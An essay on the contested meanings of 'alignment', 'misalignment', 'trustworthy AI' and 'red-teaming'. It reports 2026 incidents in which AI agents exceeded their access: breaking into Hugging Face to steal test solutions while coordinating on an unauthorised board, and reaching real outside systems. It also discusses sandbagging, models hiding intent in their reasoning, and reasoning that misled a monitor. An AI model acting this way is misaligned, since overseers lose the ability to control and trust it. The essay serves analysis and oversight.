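In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term that different groups can rally around while each gives it its own meaning. Laclau thought such terms help maintain power because they let a group present its own aims as everybody's. Hardly anyone would object to AI that is "aligned with human values", and Kirk and colleagues suggest this is because the phrase doesn't specify which values, or whose.

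Developers have to make the phrase concrete when they train a model. To collect data, they must decide what to ask the people who rate the answers, what instructions to give them and whom to hire. Kirk and colleagues group these decisions into two choices. The first is whether to ask a broad question, such as which answer is better, or a specific one, such as which answer is more honest. The second is whether to define "better" or "honest" in detailed guidelines or let raters apply their own understanding. Developers who prescribe a definition treat disagreement among raters as error, while those who let raters interpret the terms treat it as information about how people differ.

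The meaning of "aligned" depends on who defines the standard that raters apply. Google researchers working on a dialogue model told raters what counted as safe, using objectives they had derived from the company's AI principles. Anthropic researchers training a helpful and harmless assistant let raters interpret those words for themselves. If both companies had called their models aligned, the word would have meant that Google's model followed company policy and that Anthropic's suited the people it had hired. Ouyang and colleagues recognized this difficulty and named the design of a transparent alignment process as one of the biggest open questions.

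Kirk and colleagues are right that slogans such as "aligned with human values" are empty. "Empty" is a less accurate description of the word "alignment" in general, since Christiano's definition is precise and a forty-page rating manual is even more so. But the public hears the slogan while the developer follows the manual, so companies can retreat to a technical sense of the word in the way LaCroix and colleagues call glosslighting.

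### Three concepts that can conflict

Jha and colleagues start from grammar, noting that a speaker who calls something aligned must have in mind both that thing and what it is aligned with. They find three common ways of specifying the two.

| Concept | What people want to align | What they want it aligned with |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A system's measurable behaviour on particular tasks | The developer's intentions |
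| Social judiciousness | Systems in use, together with their social setting | An outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a highly advanced system is optimising for | Goals that do not lead it to take control |

By the standard of task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. Jha and colleagues place InstructGPT under this standard. By the standard of social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in actual use, create or worsen undesirable social trends such as misinformation, inequality and political polarisation. By the standard of takeover avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The fear is that a machine more intelligent than its overseers will hide its real aims from them until they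 can no longer interfere.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to hallucinate less. This improves task reliability, because users asked for true answers, and usually social judiciousness too, because the chatbot will spread less misinformation. But someone concerned with takeover may worry that this is a step backwards unless the developer also adds countermeasures. The training has made the system more competent, and may also have helped it understand its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. A system with bad aims could use that knowledge to scheme against its overseers or to underperform deliberately on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging.

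The example shows that the concepts can conflict, but not how often. Training a chatbot to stop inventing court cases does not obviously make it better at scheming, and overseers who fear a takeover also have reasons to want truthful machines. Jha and colleagues recognise that the link needs testing, and one of their questions for future experiments is how much interventions that reduce hallucination increase the abilities a scheming system would need.

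A better-supported example involves the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. A developer can train a model so that this reasoning never looks offensive or suspicious, which counts as an improvement by the standard of task reliability. But research that Jha and colleagues cite found that such training can teach a model to hide its intent, which would deprive overseers of one of their best warnings. In a more familiar conflict, a recommender system that maximises clicks does what its designers want, but may encourage addiction or polarisation as a result.

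Jha and colleagues accept that the three aims sometimes support one another in practice. Removing dangerous or biased material from training data, for instance, can help with both social harms and takeover without much reducing the abilities that customers care about. But they argue that people still have to decide what to check first. The EU's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing the concepts, so an official who orders an alignment audit has no principled basis for choosing between a test for demographic bias and a test of whether a model can copy itself without human help. An auditor could do either test well and miss the harm the official was worried about.

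The definition of task reliability is too broad. If every output short of the most competent one possible is misaligned, then a weak chess program is misaligned, and nearly all AI engineering is alignment research. Christiano's complaint about Yudkowsky's definition also applies here. However, Jha and colleagues are reporting how people use the word, and some researchers do use it this loosely.

### What an aligned system may still get wrong

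Krueger is mainly concerned that people confuse alignment with assurance, which means having good grounds to believe that a system is aligned. Developers train a model by trial and error instead of writing its goals into it, and he compares this to teaching a dog tricks with treats. They may be unable to tell whether they have succeeded. Krueger argues that when a company says its model is aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to the company's staff. He adds that researchers who call a model "pretty aligned" often mean only that it follows instructions, as a translation app does. That is a much lower standard than having values close enough to ours that we could safely let the model act on its own.

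Many researchers arguably already include checking in the meaning of "alignment". A widely cited 2023 survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues distinguishes "forward alignment", which is training a system to be aligned, from "backward alignment", which is evaluating and governing it afterwards. This broader meaning makes Krueger's problem worse in ordinary speech, because a listener cannot tell whether a company that calls its model "aligned" has only trained it to be so or has also verified the result. Krueger observes that each of the confusions he lists makes the situation look better than it is. A company would therefore have little reason to clear them up.

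The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf objects to treating alignment as safety. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she classes value alignment as a system requirement, the engineering term for a statement of what people need a system to do. Safety concerns the harm a system might do to its surroundings, even while doing exactly what people required. In her example of a self-driving car, one system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply, which she defines as more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash. In her view, confusing the two has let AI developers "abdicate safety" by presenting a system that fulfils their intentions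 as a safe one.

Many alignment researchers would agree with most of this. Christiano uses "AI safety" for reducing the harm that AI does and treats alignment as one technical problem among several. Khlaaf goes further and says alignment should not count even as a subset of safety, which is hard to accept for systems that act on their own. Her own definition of safety includes harm from failed attempts to carry out an intention, and a machine that pursues a goal other than its operator's is such a failure. Alignment seems to be part of AI safety in the way that brakes are part of car safety, in that a safety assessment should include them even though good brakes alone don't make a car safe.

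The most sweeping criticism concerns the idea that alignment is a problem that somebody could solve once and for all. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds this idea in MIRI's position that AI development should stop until the alignment problem has been solved. His case has three parts:

- Alignment has no stable target. People's values differ and change over time, and AI systems may themselves help to change them.
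- Nobody can guarantee it in general. Mathematical results show that no procedure can verify such a property for every sufficiently complex system, and even rare failures add up. A system that goes wrong once in a million requests will go wrong a thousand times in a billion.
- It would not be enough. Systems that behave well alone may behave badly together. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which groups of AI agents, all trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude, achieved business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics.

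Großmann discusses several replies. He agrees that the mathematical results, which concern the worst case, do not rule out success with a narrow task under restricted conditions. Many applications also do not need perfect behaviour. To address the changing target, other philosophers have proposed aligning AI with principles that people reach through a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. He finds this more plausible but says it replaces the question of which values are right with the question of which process is fair.

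Großmann's claim that alignment would not be enough also depends on the definition. In Yudkowsky's sense, alignment is always enough, because a machine that led to bad outcomes would not be aligned. Großmann's argument works against alignment as a property of a single model, which is what companies train for and test. Returning to Yudkowsky's broader sense avoids the argument, but then, as Christiano objects, almost any useful work on AI, or on the institutions around it, would be alignment research.

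### "Misalignment" as a name for real incidents

Until recently, "misaligned" usually described a model's tendencies, or a machine nobody had built yet. In 2026, AI companies also began using the word to describe events. OpenAI wrote that it was time for standards on sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

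The best-known of these events involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agents broke into its systems to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a contractor from another research group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents continued for several days and coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Großmann reports that METR called the episode a "misalignment incident", and that the agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

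METR's working definition is close to Christiano's. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, published by METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were "clearly against the user's intention". It scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope (overreach) and what it did to avoid detection (deception). It leaves out tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. The list can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, because METR chose the most interesting examples from its own tests and otherwise relied mainly on what companies had published.

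On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a policy for disclosing misalignment, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. As Großmann summarises them, both organisations' definitions cover unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour, whether or not it causes harm. Incident-reporting laws tend to focus on harm. One of OpenAI's cases concerned a disused wiki that its agents had filled with posts. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this fits none of the EU's reporting categories cleanly, since it involved neither a security breach nor measurable damage. The term "misalignment" therefore covers a warning sign that definitions based on harm would miss.

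Anthropic changed its description of one set of events within weeks. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. On 30 July the company said that three such incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

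New evidence prompted the change. Anthropic's researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the record after editing what it could see. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

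The two descriptions suggest different remedies. If the incidents were operational failures, the remedy is to isolate tests properly, which Anthropic thinks would have prevented all four. If they were misalignment, the model also needs to change. Anthropic has since added pre-release tests for these behaviours and removed training tasks that encouraged them. The same investigation produced both the new label and the reasons for these changes, so the label should not get credit for them.

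These cases also raise Großmann's worry about hindsight. If people settle what they intended only after something has gone wrong, they can call any bad result unintended and explain every failure as "misalignment". Anthropic's instructions had not specified which systems were part of the exercise, so its judgement depends partly on what a sensible agent should have inferred. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly notes that a bad action alone does not prove misalignment, because the model may have had benign reasons for it. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst for what The Decoder calls the agents' underlying "motives".

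The product sense is still in use. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a feature for software developers that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly, for example when deleting data or sending it elsewhere. The agent acts without waiting for the check. The feature can stop a conversation, but OpenAI warns that a flag does not establish that the agent disobeyed anyone.

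Part of the older meaning of alignment has returned. Investigators are again asking Christiano's question of whether a system was trying to do what its operators wanted. Customers' ratings of a chatbot's answers cannot settle that question. The essay *The Hugging Face Incident* describes that incident as a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend, much as earlier writers on alignment had predicted.

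These cases give less support to the fear of takeover, which concerns machines with lasting aims of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. In METR's collection, 25 of the 44 cases involved both overreach and deception, but no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. METR adds that it cannot exclude much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

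One of Anthropic's findings is nevertheless uncomfortably close to the older fear. When the company ran an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

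## Trustworthy AI: a policy label written with industry at the table

"Trustworthy AI" is a policy label for AI that meets a list of requirements, such as robustness, fairness and accountability. Governments have adopted it more readily than "alignment", and it appears in Article 1 of the EU's AI Act. Companies were promising trustworthy products before governments used the word, and company employees later helped write its best-known official definition.

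### From secure software to trusted AI

Computer scientists used "trustworthy" long before AI policy existed. In *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a US National Research Council committee applied it to networked systems that do what people require of them, and nothing else, despite accidents, mistakes and attacks. Microsoft adopted the word in 2002. According to a security specialist quoted in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the executive Craig Mundie convinced Bill Gates that the company should concentrate on security, privacy, reliability and business practices.

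On 15 January 2002 Gates told all employees that "Trustworthy Computing" was now Microsoft's highest priority. In his memo, printed in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), he promised computing as dependable as electricity or the telephone. He told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding a feature. He gave a commercial reason, saying new features would not matter unless customers trusted the software. He wrote as if making products secure and winning customers' trust were one task, although a company can do either without the other. In *Results, Not Resolutions*, Schneier (2002) called trustworthiness a worthy goal but said that trust has to be earned.

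IBM applied similar language to AI in the late 2010s. In April 2019, *Trusted AI*, by the IBM research executive Curioni, presented four "pillars of trust": fairness, explainability, transparency and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a system). IBM built software around these pillars. Its AI Fairness 360 toolkit offered more than 30 ways to measure or check fairness and ten ways to reduce bias, and a commercial product applied such checks to customers' systems. Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic (2020) report that IBM then donated its toolkits to a Linux Foundation body, which made its version of trust easy for other developers to adopt.

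In a 2020 presentation, IBM listed its membership of the EU's expert group on AI and its work with NIST, the US standards agency, on AI metrics and testing. IBM therefore took part in both efforts that produced the main official lists. This does not show that the lists came from IBM, since fairness and explainability were already popular subjects in university research.

### The Expert Group and its guidelines

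The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. One of its 52 members was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, included trade associations and counted 26 members from industry, half the group. They found only four specialists in ethics and no academic expert on data protection. The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had an employee in the group.

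Writing in her own name, Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, defends its composition in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She explains that the Commission wanted guidance developers could use, and that companies would be the ones applying it voluntarily.

The group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. They have three components, since trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. An earlier draft had combined law and ethics in a single component. Some people who commented on it feared that companies would treat ethical promises as a substitute for legal duties, so the group separated the two. It also set out four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derived seven requirements from them. The European Commission's *Ethics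 guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises these:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and resistant to attack, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and control the quality of data and access to it.
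4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and can get an explanation of its decisions.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, other living beings and future generations.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

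The group wrote a list of questions that developers could use to check each requirement. It issued the final version in July 2020, after a trial with outside organisations. Companies use the list to assess themselves, and no law requires them to do so.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI was open about its commercial purpose. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) proposes using ethics "to develop a unique brand of AI" and says that users' trust would encourage people to adopt the technology. In an interview with the German magazine *Forschung & Lehre* (2021), Metzinger said the reasoning was that Europe had already lost to the United States and China in some areas of technology, and that ethically trustworthy products might give it something distinctive to sell. Like Gates in 2002, the Commission wanted both to improve products and to give customers a reason to choose them.

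### The dispute over red lines

Metzinger says the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger says industry members then pressed to have the phrase "red lines" removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, told Klöver and Fanta that the trade association Digitaleurope had led this effort. Digitaleurope's director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, declined to comment.

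The draft published in December 2018 supports part of this account. The relevant section was by then headed "Critical concerns raised by AI", and it noted that members could not agree how serious the concerns were. On citizen scoring in limited areas of life, the draft mostly asked for transparency and a way to opt out. On autonomous weapons, it backed the European Parliament's call for a binding position but added that such weapons could also reduce collateral damage. The drafters had therefore softened the prohibitions before the public saw them, although the text does not show who insisted on this.

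The final Guidelines still contain a prohibition of a kind. They treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and state that a developer who can find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not proceed with the system in that form. Metzinger acknowledged this in his slides. But the group gave up a list of forbidden uses, which would have been much easier to check than a general instruction to weigh principles.

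In an op-ed after publication, Metzinger called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also said it was the best document of its kind in the world. His charge was "ethics washing", which he defined as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who had helped him prepare passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment with the result (Haggstrom 2019).

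Smuha answers that the group had to adopt its documents by consensus, so no interest could impose its views on the others. Each member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, and nobody did, including Metzinger. This is a good reply to any suggestion that companies dictated the text, but a weaker one to the complaint about red lines. Under a consensus rule, a few determined opponents may be enough to remove a prohibition, although the rules did allow a vote if consensus failed.

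Smuha also points out that the European Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, which expressly did not replace regulation, and had asked the same group to advise on new laws. The Commission endorsed the seven requirements, and its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that stakeholders had generally welcomed the practical guidance.

Later events partly test Metzinger's charge. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. The recommendations still appeared in June 2019, only about a month later than the draft had announced. The group used them to urge the Commission to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns". Metzinger was still dissatisfied in 2020. He and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background's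 *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its new White Paper on AI.

The AI Act nevertheless restored several of the red lines. It bans harmful forms of social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It does not cover military systems. The bans began to apply in February 2025, nearly six years after the Guidelines. The Guidelines therefore do not seem to have replaced regulation. They may have delayed it, helped bring it about, or both, but nobody knows what the Commission would have proposed without them.

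"Ethics washing" has itself become a familiar label. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, notes that some academics want to replace ethics with other tools because of ethics washing, while others warn against treating objections to ethics washing as objections to ethics. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that criticising AI can let people avoid their own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

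### Who removed the long-term risks?

The draft also had a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns". One of its footnotes warned that an AI system able to build more powerful successors might "lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had carefully built those values in. The subsection covered artificial consciousness and machines that make their own moral judgements as well. The draft described such scenarios as speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but potentially very harmful. The final version has only a footnote, which records that some members considered these long-term risks and many others thought them unrealistic.

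Companies do not seem to have been responsible for this change. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The article does not give either scholar's account. But Smuha writes that members argued about artificial general intelligence until the last hour of their last meeting, and that their opinions on it often did not follow the interests they represented. Unlike the dispute over red lines, which looks like a conflict between industry and its critics, the removal of long-term risks looks more like the disagreement among researchers about what AI safety should include.

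### International principles and American policy

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own AI principles in May 2019, and 42 countries signed up. Smuha says the OECD chose the same concept, "trustworthy AI". Several people sat on both the Commission's and the OECD's expert groups, and the Commission was itself a member of the OECD's. In June the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles based on the OECD's. As Smuha observes, the OECD principles are relatively abstract and don't specify what following them would require in practice, which presumably made them easier to endorse.

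In February 2019, two months before the Guidelines, an American executive order called for technical standards that would support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. Another, in December 2020, set principles for trustworthy AI in federal agencies but exempted defence and national security. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also had "trustworthy" in its title. By then, Congress had instructed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

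NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the others, because a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in any other respect. The Trump administration later told the agency to revise some of the framework's language.

| Subject | EU requirement (2019) | NIST characteristic (2023) |
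|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable |
| Danger to life, health or property | Technical robustness and safety | Safe |
| Attacks and breakdowns | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient |
| Personal data | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Explaining decisions | Transparency | Explainable and interpretable |
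| Disclosure and responsibility | Transparency; accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Human supervision | Human agency and oversight | None of its own; partly under "safe" |
| Effects on society and nature | Societal and environmental well-being | None of its own; environmental danger under "safe" |
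| Loss of control over advanced AI | None; a footnote on long-term risks | None |

The two lists agree on most of the harms that people already associated with AI products and differ mainly in how they divide the subject. NIST splits one European requirement into three and takes its definition of "safe" from safety engineering. The European group gave human oversight and effects on society their own headings, which makes it harder for a company to call a system trustworthy without considering them.

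Both lists offer some protection against loss of control. NIST mentions the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour, and the European checklist includes a question about whether there is a stop button. But a stop button is useful only if someone notices the problem and the system does not prevent them from pressing it. People who worry about loss of control worry that these conditions won't hold. A developer could satisfy every item in the table without testing whether a model deceives its overseers or can copy itself to another computer.

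The reason for this omission was that the lists had to apply to every kind of AI, including programs that score loan applications, which it makes no sense to test for escape. That explanation is less convincing for documents about the most capable models. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control.

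### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger also objected to the label itself. In extracts from his op-ed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argues that good, robust AI would let an unethical company behave unethically more effectively.

Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier observed that people can be betrayed by someone they trust, but at most disappointed by something they only rely on. When an alarm clock fails, for instance, we do not think it broke a promise. If AI systems are like alarm clocks in this respect, then calling one trustworthy directs attention to the product and away from the people who chose its purpose, collected its data and sold it. For example, someone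 refused a loan has a complaint against the bank, no matter how fair and explainable the bank's software is.

After similar comments on its draft, the Expert Group added a reply to the final Guidelines, saying that "trustworthy AI" refers to the whole arrangement in which people use a system, including everyone who develops, deploys or operates it. This answers the philosophical objection, since people and organisations can deserve trust, but it does not entirely answer the practical one. Most readers will take "trustworthy" to describe the AI itself, and a company can advertise a trustworthy model without saying anything about its own conduct.

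A table by IBM Research matches qualities that management writers look for in trustworthy people with qualities of trustworthy AI. It pairs competence with accuracy, and reliability with robustness, and both comparisons seem fair. But it pairs a person's concern for others with "social good", which describes what somebody uses the system for. Someone can use a model for a benevolent purpose without the model caring about anyone, so this part of trustworthiness still belongs to the user.

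The Commission wanted the word "trustworthy" to affect the public, whose trust it hoped would speed up the adoption of AI. Engineers know that they mean "dependable" by it, as in computer security, so some people would call it a harmless technical term. But the public knows only the ordinary meaning.

### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The other main objection is to what "trustworthy" has come to mean in law. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2023), argue that the Act confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They were writing about the Commission's proposal, but the final Act kept its basic design. The Act aims to promote trustworthy AI and sorts systems by risk. It bans a few uses and lets providers sell "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, once these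 meet certain requirements. The law in effect treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable enough for it to be sold.

Laux and his co-authors object that trust comes in degrees and depends on who uses a system, on whom they use it, and whether people have confidence in the institution behind it. A welfare office and a hospital could use equally accurate software and deserve different amounts of trust. Experts and providers also make most of the judgements about what is acceptable, while the people who bear the risk have little say. As a result, the public may distrust a system that deserves confidence, or trust one that does not.

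A defender of the Act can answer that a regulator needs a threshold because an official must either allow a product to be sold or refuse it. Product-safety law has long relied on acceptable risk, and the public does not vote on the permitted level, such as the rate of engine failure in aeroplanes. The final Act also gave people affected by AI more rights than the proposal had, including a right to an explanation of some decisions.

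This defends the Act as safety law, but it does not explain why the Act needs the word "trustworthy". Providers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". That is very close to the old engineering definition of safety as the absence of intolerable risk, so legislators have used a warmer word for a familiar test. The Act neither defines "trustworthy" nor requires any system to be so.

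Only some of the seven requirements became binding. High-risk systems must meet rules on data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act lists all seven requirements in its preamble but leaves environmental sustainability mostly to voluntary codes of conduct.

Technical standards narrow the term further. Providers who follow the official European standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. In 2025 the committee responsible was drafting an "AI trustworthiness framework" in two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. Separate drafts covered bias and cybersecurity. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. In November 2025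 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late.

The 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models also aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. But it classes loss of control, a fear the Expert Group had reduced to a footnote six years earlier, as a "systemic risk" that must be assessed.

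## Red-teaming: from challenging plans to probing chatbots

Models labelled "aligned" or "trustworthy" still need testing, and since about 2022 AI companies have called much of that testing red-teaming. They took the word from computer security, which had taken it from the military. Soldiers used red teams to test plans, and security specialists used them to test an organisation's defences. AI developers mostly use them to test the text and images a model produces.

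### From war games to computer security

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army used to train officers in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. Players sent written orders to an umpire, who moved the pieces and left hidden troops off the map. An officer could therefore test his plan against an opponent who was also making plans.

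The US military was using the phrase "red team" by the 1960s, when the RAND Corporation ran Cold War simulations in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) attributes the colour to the Soviet Union, whereas Majumdar and colleagues trace it to the Prussian pieces. Both could be right, since planners may have kept the Prussian colour because it suited the Soviet Union.

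Some teams challenged a decision or a shared belief without playing an enemy. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had a red team and a blue team examine which company should build an experimental aircraft. After the 1973 war took Israel almost by surprise, its military intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions. In the 2000s the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers and officials to question what a plan took for granted.

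The National Security Agency brought red teams into computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators imitated attackers to find weaknesses in classified systems. Later teams also tested locks, guards and whether staff could be tricked. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team in the security sense as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation. The group aims to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work in practice. A bank's red team, for example, looks for a way to reach customers' records and is not asked to judge whether the bank should have collected them.

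### Testing what a chatbot will write

AI companies adopted the term "red-teaming" shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In 2022 Anthropic recruited several hundred crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The workers, who had no special training, also judged how harmful the answers were. Anthropic then released all 38,961 attacks so that other developers could test their own models.

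The size of that collection is a poor guide to how many kinds of harm the workers explored. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) report in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that crowdsourced testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and that some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that take specialist knowledge or several days to bring out may have gone untested.

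In August 2023 DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosted a similar exercise as a public event. The organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), puts attendance at 2,244 and lists models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers' *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (OODA Loop) reports more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics in two and a half days. The White House supported the event, and one of its officials, Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first public assessment of its kind.

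Participants chose challenges from a *Jeopardy!*-style board. KQED reports that they earned 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people. In an ordinary security contest, they would have scored by breaking into a system. This form of red-teaming gave hackers a reason to look for discrimination, which had been marginal in both safety engineering and computer security. The organisers had also decided beforehand which harms would count and how many points each would earn.

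Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought the event made red-teaming look like a matter of clever prompting. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* points out that prompting reveals little about whether a thief could copy the model or whether someone has tampered with its training data. Many AI systems do not accept written instructions. For the next contest, the organisers asked for flaws missing from the model card, a developer's published description of a model. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* contrasts this with the earlier search for one-off failures. The new task was also closer to the military practice of questioning assumptions, because participants were checking what the developer believed about its own model.

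### Definitions with and without an adversary

President Biden gave the term an official definition on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It says that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this work, so a test without adversarial methods could also qualify. The flaws could be discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour or risks of misuse.

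The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noticed the difference from the security definition and called the order's version an "umbrella term" that arguably covered automated scanning and bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report faults. NIST later used the first sentence of the order's definition as its glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*. It left out the part about adversarial methods, so the entry doesn't mention an adversary, although the glossary's entry for "red team" does.

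*AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines red-teaming as a safety and security evaluation by a third party, which would exclude the internal teams that AI companies advertise.

Companies have described how they red-team more often than they have defined the term. Google calls its red team "ethical hackers" and has them test for model theft as well as bad answers. NVIDIA looks for weaknesses throughout development and runs tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined failure. OpenAI described starting with a hypothesis about which areas were riskiest, testing those and then adjusting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged that the term had no settled definition.

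| Source of the definition or practice | What people test | Is an adversary required? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, security definition | An organisation's defences | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110 | An AI system, for flaws of any kind | No, though usual |
| NIST, AI definition | An AI system, for flaws of any kind | Not mentioned |
| CISA | An AI system's safety and security | Not mentioned, but testers must be a third party |
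| Anthropic's 2022 exercise | A chatbot's answers | Yes, in that workers tried to provoke harm |
| Google | Models and the applications built on them | Yes |
| NVIDIA | The whole development process | Not for every exercise |
| OpenAI, for GPT-4 | The areas it judged riskiest | Not specified |

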